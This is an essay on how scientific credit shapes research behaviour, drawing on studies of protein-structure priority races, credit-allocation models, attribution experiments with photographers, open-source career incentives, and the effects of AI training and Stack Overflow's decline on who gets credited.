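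Tao (2026) made a similar argument on Mastodon on 8 September. He wrote that, with AI able to solve so many problems, promising problems to work on are now the scarce resource, and even a rumour that someone has found one can set off a huge effort to solve it before the original project is finished. Researchers may therefore have an incentive to stop sharing research directions at all. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) extends the worry to the lists of open questions that mathematicians publish to attract others to their subject, calling such a list "a bullseye painted on your field" because anyone can paste a question from it into a chatbot and wait an hour or two for an answer.

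The argument is persuasive for early ideas but less so for finished ones. A researcher who fears being overtaken also has a reason to publish quickly, because a dated preprint establishes priority. When word of their progress got out, Buckmaster and Alpöge released everything they had verified, weeks earlier than planned. Fear of AI may therefore lead researchers to say less in seminars and publish more hastily. Even rivals still benefit from openness. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, used an idea from one of OpenAI's published manuscripts.

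There is very little evidence that mathematicians have become more secretive. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs in the autumn about their careers and their use of AI. A single survey like this can record fears in useful detail, but it can't show whether people share less than they did a year ago. Hagen's *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) invited mathematicians to answer questions about AI and their working circumstances, and he says it is not a rigorous survey. The answers are public, so it is also likely to miss anyone who has decided to keep quiet.

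Some mathematicians also kept their work secret long before anyone could hand an idea to 10,000 agents. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. To detect a change since September, researchers would need a baseline, such as the number of new open-problem lists each year or the usual gap between the first talk about a result and the preprint. They could compare fields where AI now solves many problems with fields where it solves few. If Tao is right, talks should start coming later in the first group, and some of the lists should stop.

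## Races to publish protein structures: what credit does to research

Tao's fear that researchers will stop sharing their ideas rests on an assumption about why they share them. The standard account comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who asked in 1957 why scientists fight so bitterly over who discovered something first. He answered that scientists give a discovery away by publishing it, since anyone can then use it, and keep only other people's recognition that they found it. Merton wrote that "property rights in science become whittled down to just this one", a line that Hill and Stein (2025) quote at the start of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*.

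If he was right, changing how credit works should change what scientists do. The economists Ryan Hill of Northwestern University and Carolyn Stein of the University of California, Berkeley, have measured part of this effect using records of protein structures.

### Why scientists publish at all

When Galileo noticed in 1610 that Saturn seemed to have a companion on each side, he announced it as a scrambled string of letters. He could unscramble it later to prove he had been first, but until then nobody else learned what he had seen.

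Giving credit only to those who publish makes this kind of secrecy risky. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why in 1994. A university can't easily observe how hard a scientist is thinking, and it can't reward a discovery she keeps to herself, but it can see who published first. A scientist who withholds a result gets no reward for it and may lose the credit to a rival, so she has a reason to share it with everyone, including the rival. Patents also reward disclosure, but they let the owner charge for the invention or forbid its use. Priority gives a scientist neither right, so the public gets the result free.

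Dasgupta and David also explained why a team that publishes second tends to get little credit. It can't prove that it would have finished without reading the first team's paper. Even if sharing the credit would be better for science, readers have no easy way to tell whether the second team copied the first.

Darwin noticed a drawback of the system in the nineteenth century. Naturalists added to each species' name the name of the first person to describe it. He thought this put "a premium on hasty and careless work", because a description of two or three words was enough to secure the credit.

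### What second place costs

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays at the crystals and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern, which can take months or years. They can rarely patent a structure, so credit is a large part of their reward.

Nearly all journals require researchers to deposit a protein's structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), before the paper comes out. The archive records the deposit date but keeps the structure confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Even the journal's reviewers don't see the data. If a second team deposits its structure during those months, it must have finished without seeing the first team's. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017 in which the teams had worked on the same protein or a very similar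 one. These races involved about 5% of the structures in their sample. The archive releases every structure after a year even if no paper appears, so they could also see the projects that losing teams abandoned.

In one race, Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were studying the same pair of linked proteins. Leiden collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine deposited its structure first, by a week. Irvine's structure came out on 19 June 2013, two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, a much less prestigious journal, and received 39.

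That race was fairly typical of races to publish protein structures. Winning teams published 88% of their projects. Losing a race lowered the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, and the chance of reaching one of the ten leading journals by about six points, from 32%. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations over five years, so the winner took about 56% of the pair's citations, whereas economists' models of such races usually assume that the winner takes everything.

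The comparison is only fair if chance decides most races. It does not decide all of them, since 28% of winning teams came from the world's top 50 universities, compared with 22% of losing teams. But the citations Hill and Stein predicted from each team's past record were only about 6% higher for winners, and adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results. The two teams' data were also almost equally good. The estimates are therefore convincing, but they cover only teams that lose at the last minute.

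Journal placement accounts for most of the citation penalty for publishing second. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the second received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Editors of the top journals appear to reject the second paper unless they have already accepted it or are well into reviewing it.

Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later papers over the next five years, and those near the start of their careers received 34% fewer. These early-career scientists were 12% less likely to publish again in medicine or the life sciences. After ten years, the estimates were smaller and too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

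Only a third of the losing papers cited the winner, despite the norm that a researcher who discovers something independently should still cite whoever published first. When the papers came out less than a month apart, fewer than 14% did, probably because many authors had no time to add a reference. Even with a gap of more than eight months, only 64% did.

Hill and Stein also described a promising project to structural biologists and asked how likely another team was to publish first, and what they expected to happen if that team's paper appeared in *Science*. The last column of the table covers the real races closest to this scenario.

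| | Biologists' average guess | All the data | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of looser overlap than two teams solving the same protein. Even so, the gaps are large enough to suggest that scientists fear losing considerably more than they need to.

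Some teams learned before they had finished that they had lost the race. They took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams beaten at the last minute, and used the time to add more structures and to write about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use an existing structure as a template for solving their own. The winner's publication therefore helped the losing teams, which is the benefit Dasgupta and David had in mind.

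### Rushing the most important work

Darwin's complaint was about quality, which is hard to measure in most fields. In Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, the same two economists start with a model of a scientist deciding how long to spend on a project. Its value to her is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

Here m is the time she spends and r is the rate at which she discounts later rewards. P is the project's potential, or how much the field wants the answer. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with m. With probability π she finishes first and gets the larger share of credit, a. Otherwise she gets the smaller share, b.

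If a scientist waits, the quality of her work goes up but her chance of publishing first goes down. A project's importance multiplies everything else in the model, so importance alone gives her no reason to hurry. But important projects attract more rivals, which makes waiting riskier. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush most on the most important questions.

Researchers can check this because the PDB scores every structure on objective measures, such as how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the model fits the data. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what scientists knew beforehand, including the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated potential with proteins at the 10th.

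The high-potential proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took around 1.8 years. The structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure of average quality down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Rushing is not the only possible explanation for the gap in quality. Important proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Careless scientists might also be drawn to fashionable proteins, but when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, the gap was still about half a standard deviation. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant, which weakens the case that rushing caused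 the gap.

Better evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. They publish papers on only about a fifth of those structures and have less reason to worry about priority. Quality fell less steeply with importance for these groups than for everyone else, which suggests that the difficulty of important proteins doesn't fully explain the decline. The comparison could mislead if the groups tended to choose the easier of the important proteins. In an experiment, Hill and Stein also described hypothetical projects to researchers in several fields. Those who read that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

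Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. This usually requires a whole new experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion with a wider range of costs per structure. These figures leave out whatever other scientists gained from having a rough structure two months earlier.

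One remedy is to give more credit to the runner-up. *PLoS Biology* will consider papers whose authors have recently lost a race, which it compares to reaching the top of Everest second. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan tested this idea in a simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021). Rewarding priority led their simulated scientists to run smaller and less reliable studies, and rewarding second results reduced the effect. Making studies harder to start also reduced it, because scientists then had less to gain from rushing on to the next project. Reforms that speed up publication could make the problem worse.

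### When fair credit sends people to the wrong problem

Credit also affects which problems people choose. Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, proved that a seemingly fair rule for giving credit will in general lead researchers to choose the wrong mix of problems. Under this rule, credit is proportional to the value of a discovery and is split equally among those who make it.

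Suppose two researchers each choose one of two problems, and each has a one-in-two chance of solving the one she picks. Problem A is worth 10 to the public and problem B is worth 6. If both choose A, the chance that at least one solves it is 3/4, so the public can expect 7.5. If they choose different problems, the public can expect 5 from A and 3 from B, or 8 in total.

If the credit matches the value, both researchers will stay on A, where each can expect half of 7.5, or 3.75. A researcher who moved to B could expect only 3. Now suppose the profession undervalues A and gives only 7 in credit for solving it.

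| | Expected value to the public | Each researcher's expected credit if A earns 10 | Each researcher's expected credit if A earns 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 7.5 | 3.75 and 3.75 | 2.625 and 2.625 |
| One on A, one on B | 8 | 5 and 3 | 3.5 and 3 |

If the credit for A is 7, a researcher sharing it does better by moving to B, and the public gains even though the credit is now wrong. The same holds for a priority race if both researchers are equally likely to finish first, because each then gets half the credit on average, just as they would by sharing it.

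The error in credit helps only if it is the right size. If the credit for A is between 4.5 and 8, the researchers split up. If it is below 4.5, they both work on B, and the public can expect only 4.5. To set credit well, a prize committee would have to know the value and difficulty of every problem in advance, and none does. Kleinberg and Oren's result is more useful as a warning against assuming that accurate credit is always best than as a guide to distorting it.

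In this example the public loses only 6% of the best possible result. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student project that extends the model, reports that the loss can approach half in the worst cases. The students added a penalty for the disappointment of seeing someone else solve your problem. Among equally able researchers, a suitable penalty guaranteed at least two-thirds of the best result, because it discouraged crowding onto the same problems. Structural biologists' exaggerated fear of losing races may therefore do some good by pushing a few of them towards proteins that nobody else is studying.

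Carmon and colleagues also tried giving full credit to everyone who solves a problem. Researchers then had no reason to avoid problems that others were working on, and in the extreme case they all worked on the same one. Journals that protect runners-up should therefore reduce rushing, but they also make crowded problems more attractive.

### Credit that follows reputation

Merton described a different distortion in 1968. Drawing on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he observed that when a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, separately or together, people tend to credit the famous one. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Merton later acknowledged that he had relied on the interviews so heavily that Zuckerman should have been his co-author.

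The Matthew effect is hard to separate from merit because famous scientists may be famous for doing better work. Protein races help because both teams publish the same discovery. Hill and Stein divided the teams into higher and lower reputation by the number of citations their records predicted. Between teams of similar standing, the winner took about 55% of the pair's citations. The winner's share was 65% when a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, but only 46% when the low-reputation team won, so the losing team received more citations. The quality of the structures did not explain the difference.

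In Kleinberg and Oren's model, even credit that favors the famous can be useful. Suppose that one of the two researchers is famous and gets all the credit whenever both solve A. The other then gets credit for A only if she solves it and the famous one fails. That gives her a one-in-four chance of earning 10, for an expected 2.5. She can expect 3 from B, so she works on B and the two split up as the public would want. This does little for her, since she is left with the less valuable problem because of who she is. The model also assumes that she stays in research, whereas newcomers in Hill and Stein's data were more likely to leave after losing a race.

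Rubin and Schneider (2021) showed that when several people make the same discovery, members of a marginalised group can get less credit purely because of how scientific communities are structured, even if nobody is biased and everyone is equally skilled.

Joint papers create another problem, because readers can't see who did what. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, so a committee deciding whether to give someone tenure, a permanent post, has to guess. A 2021 study by Heather Sarsons, Klarita Gërxhani, Ernesto Reuben and Arthur Schram compared tenure decisions for male and female academic economists with similar records. Men were about equally likely to get tenure whether they wrote alone or with others, but women were less likely to get it the more of their work they had co-authored. Tenure records can't rule out every other explanation, so the team also ran two experiments and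 found bias in how people divided the credit for group work.

Expectations about credit can also affect who is listed as an author. *Markets for Scientific Attribution* (Gans and Murray, 2014) models how a senior scientist decides whether to make a junior colleague a co-author, given how the rest of the field is likely to divide the credit between them.

### When an AI system uses a finding without citing it

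None of these studies measured what happens when an AI system uses a finding without naming its author. Unlike a team that loses a race, the author has already published first. She loses a mention she might have had if a person had done the AI system's work, but no rival receives it instead.

Hill and Stein's model implies that if AI systems left out everyone's name, fewer scientists would start projects, but those who did would face fewer rivals and take more care. This is because the rewards for first and second place would shrink in the same proportion, which has the same effect in the model as making every project less important. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it assumes that AI doesn't enter the races itself. AI has already entered them in mathematics, where Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their results when they heard about OpenAI's, much as the model would predict. AI also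 makes studies easier to start, which would make the harm from racing worse in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues.

The loss of credit is unlikely to be even. A chatbot may learn a useful method and never credit its source, yet still name the person who proved a famous theorem. Kleinberg and Oren's example suggests that researchers would then move away from the kinds of work that go uncredited. Nobody controls how many would move, so the shift might happen to relieve a crowded field, or it might be large enough to empty it.

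Dasgupta and David's argument about disclosure also applies here, but more strongly in some fields than in others. If publishing brings less credit, keeping a result secret becomes more attractive, at least to someone who can profit from the secret, such as a chemist with a valuable industrial process. A structural biologist usually can't profit that way, so she would probably either go on publishing or not start the research.

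AlphaFold, a very successful AI system, learned to predict a protein's shape from its sequence by training on structures in the PDB. DeepMind introduced it in 2018 and made it far more accurate in 2020. The PDB's files are in the public domain, so copyright requires no credit, but the archive asks users to credit the scientists who deposited the structures. The main AlphaFold paper cites the archive as a whole, and could hardly have listed the people behind more than 100,000 structures. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hill and Stein's data end before the 2020 version. Comparing deposits before and after that version would not isolate the effect of lost credit, because AlphaFold also changed how much biologists need new experimental structures.

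*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent argument that original research depends on credit. A paper written with a language model's help may contain ideas whose originators get no citation. In standard economic models of growth, researchers invest in new ideas because they capture some of the return. If credit becomes less reliable, Castellacci and colleagues expect researchers to produce too little original work and to recombine existing ideas instead. This is a reasonable prediction from theory, but they do not measure it.

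The data they do cite cover researchers who use AI, not those whose work AI uses. Hao and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63% as AI spread. Kleinberg and Oren describe this kind of crowding, but Castellacci and colleagues explain it differently, saying that AI draws people to areas with plenty of data. Productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the gap in output doesn't show what AI did for them.

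AI can invent references as well as omit them. Castellacci and colleagues report an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. An invented reference credits nobody and may take the place of a citation to a real author's work.

Structural biologists guessed wrong about races, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys on AI. Researchers could greatly overestimate how much credit they lose to AI and still change their behaviour because of that belief. Measuring the real loss would require something like Hill and Stein's matched pairs, such as pairs of similar papers where AI systems happened to use only one. This would be difficult because outsiders seldom know which papers a system has used.

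Undisclosed help from AI may also make it harder to assign credit among people. Castellacci and colleagues cite research finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclosed using a language model, and that readers rated a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learned that AI had helped. Authors therefore have a reason not to disclose it, and a hiring committee can't tell how much of a paper its author could have written alone. Tenure committees already have to guess how much each human co-author contributed, and in economics their guesses have favoured men.

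## What creators give up, and gain, for their names

Hill and Stein had to measure credit in citations and careers because structural biologists can rarely sell a protein structure. Photographers do sell their work, so researchers can measure how much money photographers would give up to be named. *What's a Name Worth?* (2013) reports three experiments on this question by Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns, two law professors and a management researcher.

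### What photographers charged

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 180 who understood the rules. Each uploaded a nature photograph and learned that it would compete with 99 others for a $1,000 prize. Each then named the lowest price she would accept for her chance at the prize, not for the photograph itself. If a buyer offered more, she received the amount offered and gave up any claim to the $1,000.

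A third of the photographers, chosen at random, heard nothing more. Sprigman and colleagues told the others that if they sold their chance and the photograph then won, a major website would publish it, either with or without the photographer's name. Anyone who wanted to be published therefore had a reason to ask for less. The second experiment repeated the first with 77 professionals and serious amateurs, who spent an average of 21 hours a week on photography, compared with fewer than six for the casual photographers.

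| If the photographer sold her chance and the photograph won | Average price, casual photographers | Average price, serious photographers |
|---|---|---|
| It would not be published | $177 | $440 |
| It would be published without her name | $227 | $339 |
| It would be published with her name | $132 | $235 |

The serious photographers asked for $205 less, nearly half the price, when selling could get them published with credit. Sprigman and colleagues divide this by the photographers' own estimate of their chance of winning, about 50%, and get a value of $415. But that figure covers both publication and credit. The credit line alone accounts for the difference between the last two rows, which is about $104 for the serious photographers and $94 for the casual ones. Only 57 serious photographers were in those two groups, so their $104 difference could easily be due to chance. The $94 difference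 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Overconfidence also makes the dollar amounts unreliable. With 100 entries, an average chance at the prize was worth $10, but almost half of the casual photographers put their odds of winning above 50%. The buyers were also fictitious, as Sprigman and colleagues told the participants afterwards. The finding that credit lowers the price is therefore more believable than any particular figure. A similar study with a $50 prize also found a discount for credited publication, but it was only about 17%.

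Casual photographers asked for more when the website would leave out their names than when it would not publish the photograph at all. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that some people would rather not be published than be published without credit.

### Starting with a right to credit

The third experiment tested whether people value credit more when they already have a right to it. About 420 new recruits from Mechanical Turk each offered a photograph to a graphic designer, who would choose one of five to use in a contest with a $200 prize. A major website would show the winning design.

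Half of the photographers first set a price for a use that would print their name beside the designer's. Sprigman and colleagues then told them that some designers did not want to share credit, and asked what they would charge for an uncredited use. The other half priced the uncredited use first, and were then told that some designers were willing to share credit.

| | Started with credit | Started without credit |
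|---|---|---|
| Average price with credit | $40.17 | $38.75 |
| Average price without credit | $54.94 | $42.36 |
| Value of the credit | $14.77 | $3.61 |

Photographers who started with credit wanted four times as much to give it up as those who started without it would sacrifice to get it. Economists call this tendency to demand more for something you own than you would pay to acquire it the endowment effect. Sprigman and colleagues also told some photographers that the starting rule came from US copyright law. This made no difference, so the researchers suspect that a sense of ownership mattered more than what the law might lead people to think authors deserve.

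The order of the questions may explain part of the result. Both groups started at about $40, which is the prize divided by the number of photographs, and seem to have adjusted from there. Someone who has just asked for $42 may be reluctant to ask for less, even if she values credit highly.

### Who holds the right at the start

Suppose a designer wants sole credit and will pay up to $50 for a photograph. If the law gives photographers no right to credit, the average photographer in the experiment would accept $42.36, and the two can make a deal. If the law gives her that right but lets her waive it, she wants $54.94, and the deal fails.

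In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, it would not matter who first held a legal right, because people would trade it until it reached whoever valued it most. Since bargaining does have costs, his followers advise lawmakers to give each right to the person likely to value it most. The third experiment makes this advice harder to follow, because receiving the right makes people value it more. Sprigman and colleagues conclude that the US should be cautious about adopting a general right to credit, even one that authors could waive. Schultz (2012) agreed in *What's in a Name?*, his review of an earlier draft, that the results do not support mandatory attribution.

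But Sprigman and colleagues' own figures suggest that such a right would cost little when the buyer doesn't mind naming the author. The credited prices were $40.17 and $38.75, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The right would mainly affect buyers for whom giving credit is a burden. Some of their deals would fail, but a supporter could reply that the right is meant to prevent uncredited uses. Sprigman and colleagues accept that the question is partly moral and that their data are far from settling it.

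AI developers are probably among the buyers who would find it burdensome to give credit. The film and software industries have objected to attribution rules because so many people contribute to each product, and far more people contribute to a model's training data. If authors had a waivable right to credit for training, a developer that couldn't name them would have to pay each one to waive it, probably at the higher price. Without such a right, authors who want credit have to offer something for it, and most have no chance to bargain with a developer.

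### When asking for credit costs nothing

Until May 2004, people who released work under a Creative Commons licence could choose whether to require credit. According to Creative Commons' *Announcing (and explaining) our new 2.0 licenses* (2004), 97–98% required it. The organisation therefore made attribution standard, cutting the number of licences from eleven to six. It promised to consider restoring the choice if there was "a huge uprising". Licensors could still publish anonymously or ask users to remove their names.

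Nearly everyone who gave their work away still wanted credit for it. This doesn't show how much they wanted it, because they gave up nothing by requiring it. If the licence menu selected "yes" by default, some may just not have changed it.

The new rule had critics. *Why do you have to chose the "Attribution" option* (Grimmelmann, 2004), a message to the organisation's mailing list that August, quotes both sides. One contributor said that fewer licences would make choosing easier and that authors could always waive credit. A critic replied that by this logic two licences would be enough, since people could waive whatever they didn't want. The third experiment supports the critic, because people who receive a right by default are less inclined to give it up.

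The 2004 licences also let authors require a link back to their work, where reasonably practicable. Creative Commons specified that the link had to lead to the work's copyright and licensing notice, to stop people using the requirement to drive traffic to unrelated sites.

Wikipedia's contributors also favored links. Creative Commons' *wikipedia and attribution* (2009) reports a survey on the English and German editions about how people should credit an article they reuse. A link to the article ranked first, followed by credit to a group such as the Wikipedia community. Copying the full list of authors in every case ranked fifth out of six, ahead only of no credit. These contributors wanted acknowledgement, but most did not insist on seeing their own names.

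### Credit as a signal to employers

Open-source programmers may give up money now to earn more later. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argued that a programmer contributes when the benefits are worth more to her than her time. Some benefits are immediate, such as fixing a bug that annoys her. Others come later, when her work impresses employers or other programmers. Her incentive to impress them is stronger when they can see the work, when extra effort visibly improves it, and when the result reveals how talented she is.

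Outsiders can read open-source code, see who wrote each part and judge whether the problem was hard. A company's code is usually secret, and a manager may have made the important decisions. Lerner and Tirole noted that Apple had stopped naming key programmers in its products, partly for fear that competitors would hire them away. Their theory also predicts that volunteers will neglect manuals for beginners, because few programmers will notice a clear one, though they notice good work on an operating system.

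The Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers write widely used web-server software, ranks its contributors. Anyone whose code it accepts is a developer. Developers who contribute significantly over time can become committers, who may change the code directly, and a few later join a management committee or the board. *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) compared 137 contributors in the United States and found that those with higher ranks earned more, but those who had only contributed more did not.

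That comparison could not rule out that the best programmers get both high ranks and high salaries. Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2008), in *Economic Returns to Open Source Participation*, therefore followed 147 people between 1999 and 2002 and estimated an equation of this form:

log(wage) = personal constant + a × (lines of code) + b × (rank) + other factors

The personal constant accounts for anything about a programmer that stays the same, such as intelligence, so the equation in effect compares each person's pay across years. The estimate of b was 0.132 for committers. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means their pay was e^0.132 − 1, or about 14%, higher than it would have been with no rank. Pay was 29% higher for members of a management committee and those above them. The number of lines of code and the lowest rank, which required only one contribution, made practically no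 difference to pay.

*All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013), a later study over six years, found a smaller premium of up to 18%. Contributors who managed open-source projects earned a further premium if their paid jobs were also in IT management.

These are still correlations, and the samples are small. The personal constant can't account for a programmer who is improving quickly, which might earn her both a promotion at Apache and a pay rise at work. But the contrast between rank and volume is informative because both measures come from the same people. An employer can understand a rank in seconds, while judging thousands of lines of code takes time and expertise. This limits how much a licence notice can raise a programmer's salary, since it shows that she contributed but not what other programmers thought of her work.

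### What programmers do before changing jobs

If programmers contribute partly to impress employers, they should contribute more when they are looking for work. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, tested this with 22,896 GitHub users whose profiles showed a move to another city between 2015 and 2021. About a third had also changed employer. The researchers compared the two groups because moving disrupts anyone's work, but only people changing jobs have new employers to impress.

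They counted changes to projects with a single author, since an employer can attribute all of that work to one person. The job changers and the comparison group followed similar trends until about 15 months before the move. From then until the move, the job changers were about 12% more active. The gap was widest 10 to 14 months before the move, when people would be preparing applications. After the move, the job changers became less active than the comparison group.

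The increase in work was largest in the best-paid programming languages, and most of it went into projects that other users had not bookmarked or copied. People who joined the largest technology companies showed no clear increase, perhaps because they already had impressive credentials.

Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck estimate that job searches account for 4.9% of all open-source activity. They multiply the 12% increase by 15/36, assuming that programmers change jobs every three years and search for 15 months each time. The calculation is rough, and it extends a result about single-author projects to open source as a whole. Learning a new programming language before applying for jobs would also look much like showing off to employers. Students and universities were among the most common starting points for the job changes, so final-year coursework could explain part of the increase. But some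 people in the comparison group had probably changed jobs without updating their profiles, which would make the estimate too low.

Even if the estimate is right, most open-source work is done for other reasons. In the surveys that Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck review, programmers tend to put more weight on enjoyment, learning, shared values and their own need for the software than on their careers. They may understate their ambition to researchers, but someone who fixes a bug because it keeps crashing her server has a reason to fix it even without credit. Losing credit should matter most to newcomers, since a 2021 survey by Gerosa and colleagues found career incentives especially relevant to them.

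Training a model on a programmer's repository leaves her name on GitHub, and an employer who looks her up sees the same record as before. But she loses out if fewer people discover her by using her code. AI coding tools may hurt her more by making her record less informative, much as undisclosed AI help makes a researcher's papers harder to judge.

### What authors want from AI developers

Campaigners often ask AI developers for consent, credit and compensation, a trio that Monica Boța-Moisin proposed in 2017 to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers about all three. They concluded that the role of each in protecting creative workers is "not as straightforward" as the public debate suggests. Interviews can reveal complications, but 20 people are too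 few to show which demand matters most to creative workers in general.

*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports a larger set of answers, from about 250 artists. Of these artists, 81% said developers should have to disclose in detail which art they train on. They agreed much less about ownership and money. While 44% said AI-generated work in an artist's style should belong to that artist, 36% said it should not. About a third chose a flat fee or a share of revenue as fair compensation, 20% would donate their work, and 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit.

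The artists strongly supported disclosure of what developers have used, but disclosure is different from credit, and their answers don't show how many of them would accept less money in return for being named.

Programmers put more emphasis on permission. For *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues surveyed 32 people who build, use or study code-generating models. Six of them had asked for their code to be removed from the Stack, a large training dataset of permissively licensed programs. As a group, the respondents cared most about intellectual property, environmental harm and the rights of the people whose data developers use, including consent. They tended to overlook labour rights. The six who had opted out stressed that developers should ask first, which a permissive licence does not require. But people who opt out are bound to care about consent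 more than most.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that consent has to come before compensation. This makes sense, because an author who can't refuse has little power to bargain over price or credit. But none of this research made authors choose between consent, credit and payment. An experiment like the one with the graphic designer could do this by asking authors to price a training licence, with credit included from the start for only half of them.

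The default also affects how to interpret the number of people who opt out. The Stack's developers include a programmer's code unless she objects. Sprigman and colleagues cite an experiment on organ donation in which 42% of people agreed to donate when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. If programmers behave similarly, many who have never asked the Stack to remove their code might have refused if its developers had asked permission first.

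## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT: contributions to a public commons

Stack Overflow's public records show what programmers did, not just what they say about credit in surveys. Anyone can ask a programming question on the site, which opened in 2008, and volunteers earn votes and points instead of money for answering. The site has roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). This archive is a commons, a resource that people build together and anyone may use. AI developers used it to train chatbots, and new questions have almost stopped since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It is much less clear whether the loss of credit contributed to the decline.

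### Points, names and a licence

Readers vote each answer up or down. An upvote earns the author 10 reputation points, and she gets another 15 if the asker accepts the answer. Her total appears beside her name on everything she posts. A user with 2,000 points can also edit other people's posts without approval, and one with 3,000 can vote to close a question. An employer can read the score at a glance, as with a rank at Apache.

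Stack Overflow users publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence that requires anyone who reuses them to credit the author and to share adaptations on the same terms. In 2009 Jeff Atwood, one of the site's founders, said he expected anyone who republished answers to name each author, link to the original question and link each name to a profile where readers could see the author's other posts.

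Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that early language models such as Meta's LLaMA drew heavily on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. A programmer who pastes an error message into a chatbot may get much the same solution as on Stack Overflow, but by default she doesn't see who wrote it and can't upvote them. Stack Overflow's licence may not help the original author if the training is fair use.

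A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow loses information too. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) points out that an old answer had a date and often a comment warning that it no longer worked in newer versions. Her conversation with the chatbot is also private, so the next person with the same problem can't find it.

### The agreement with OpenAI

Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written by it. On 6 May 2024 the company announced a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* says OpenAI would use the site's content and its users' feedback to improve its models, and would "provide attribution to the Stack Overflow community within ChatGPT". On the network's discussion board, staff assured users that the company required partners to give credit that complied with the licence.

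The promise covers two very different uses of the posts. SiliconANGLE's *Stack Overflow to provide coding knowledge for OpenAI models* (2024) reported that ChatGPT would be able to fetch information from relevant posts when a user asked a coding question. The system can then link to the post it looked up, though chatbots' links can be inaccurate. But The Stack's news report *OpenAI and Stack Overflow* quotes a description of the service OpenAI had signed up for as access to the public dataset "to train and fine-tune large language models". A model trained on millions of posts has no particular post to link to.

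The wording also assigns the credit to the community, whereas the licence protects individual authors. A link labelled "Stack Overflow" might bring the company visitors, and anyone who clicked would find the author's name, but the link would add nothing to her reputation among those who didn't click.

Some contributors tried to withdraw their work. Two days after the partnership announcement, Werdmuller (2024) reported in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* that the company was banning users who deleted their answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training data. He wrote that the protesters were particularly angry about how quickly the company had reversed its policy on generative AI. Deleting answers could achieve little, because authors can't revoke a Creative Commons licence once they have granted it, and anyone can download the whole archive from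 the Internet Archive.

The protest shows that some people cared enough to destroy work they were proud of, but we can't tell from it whether being credited by name in ChatGPT would have satisfied them. They could have been objecting to the lack of consent, to a company selling what they had given away, or to the change of policy.

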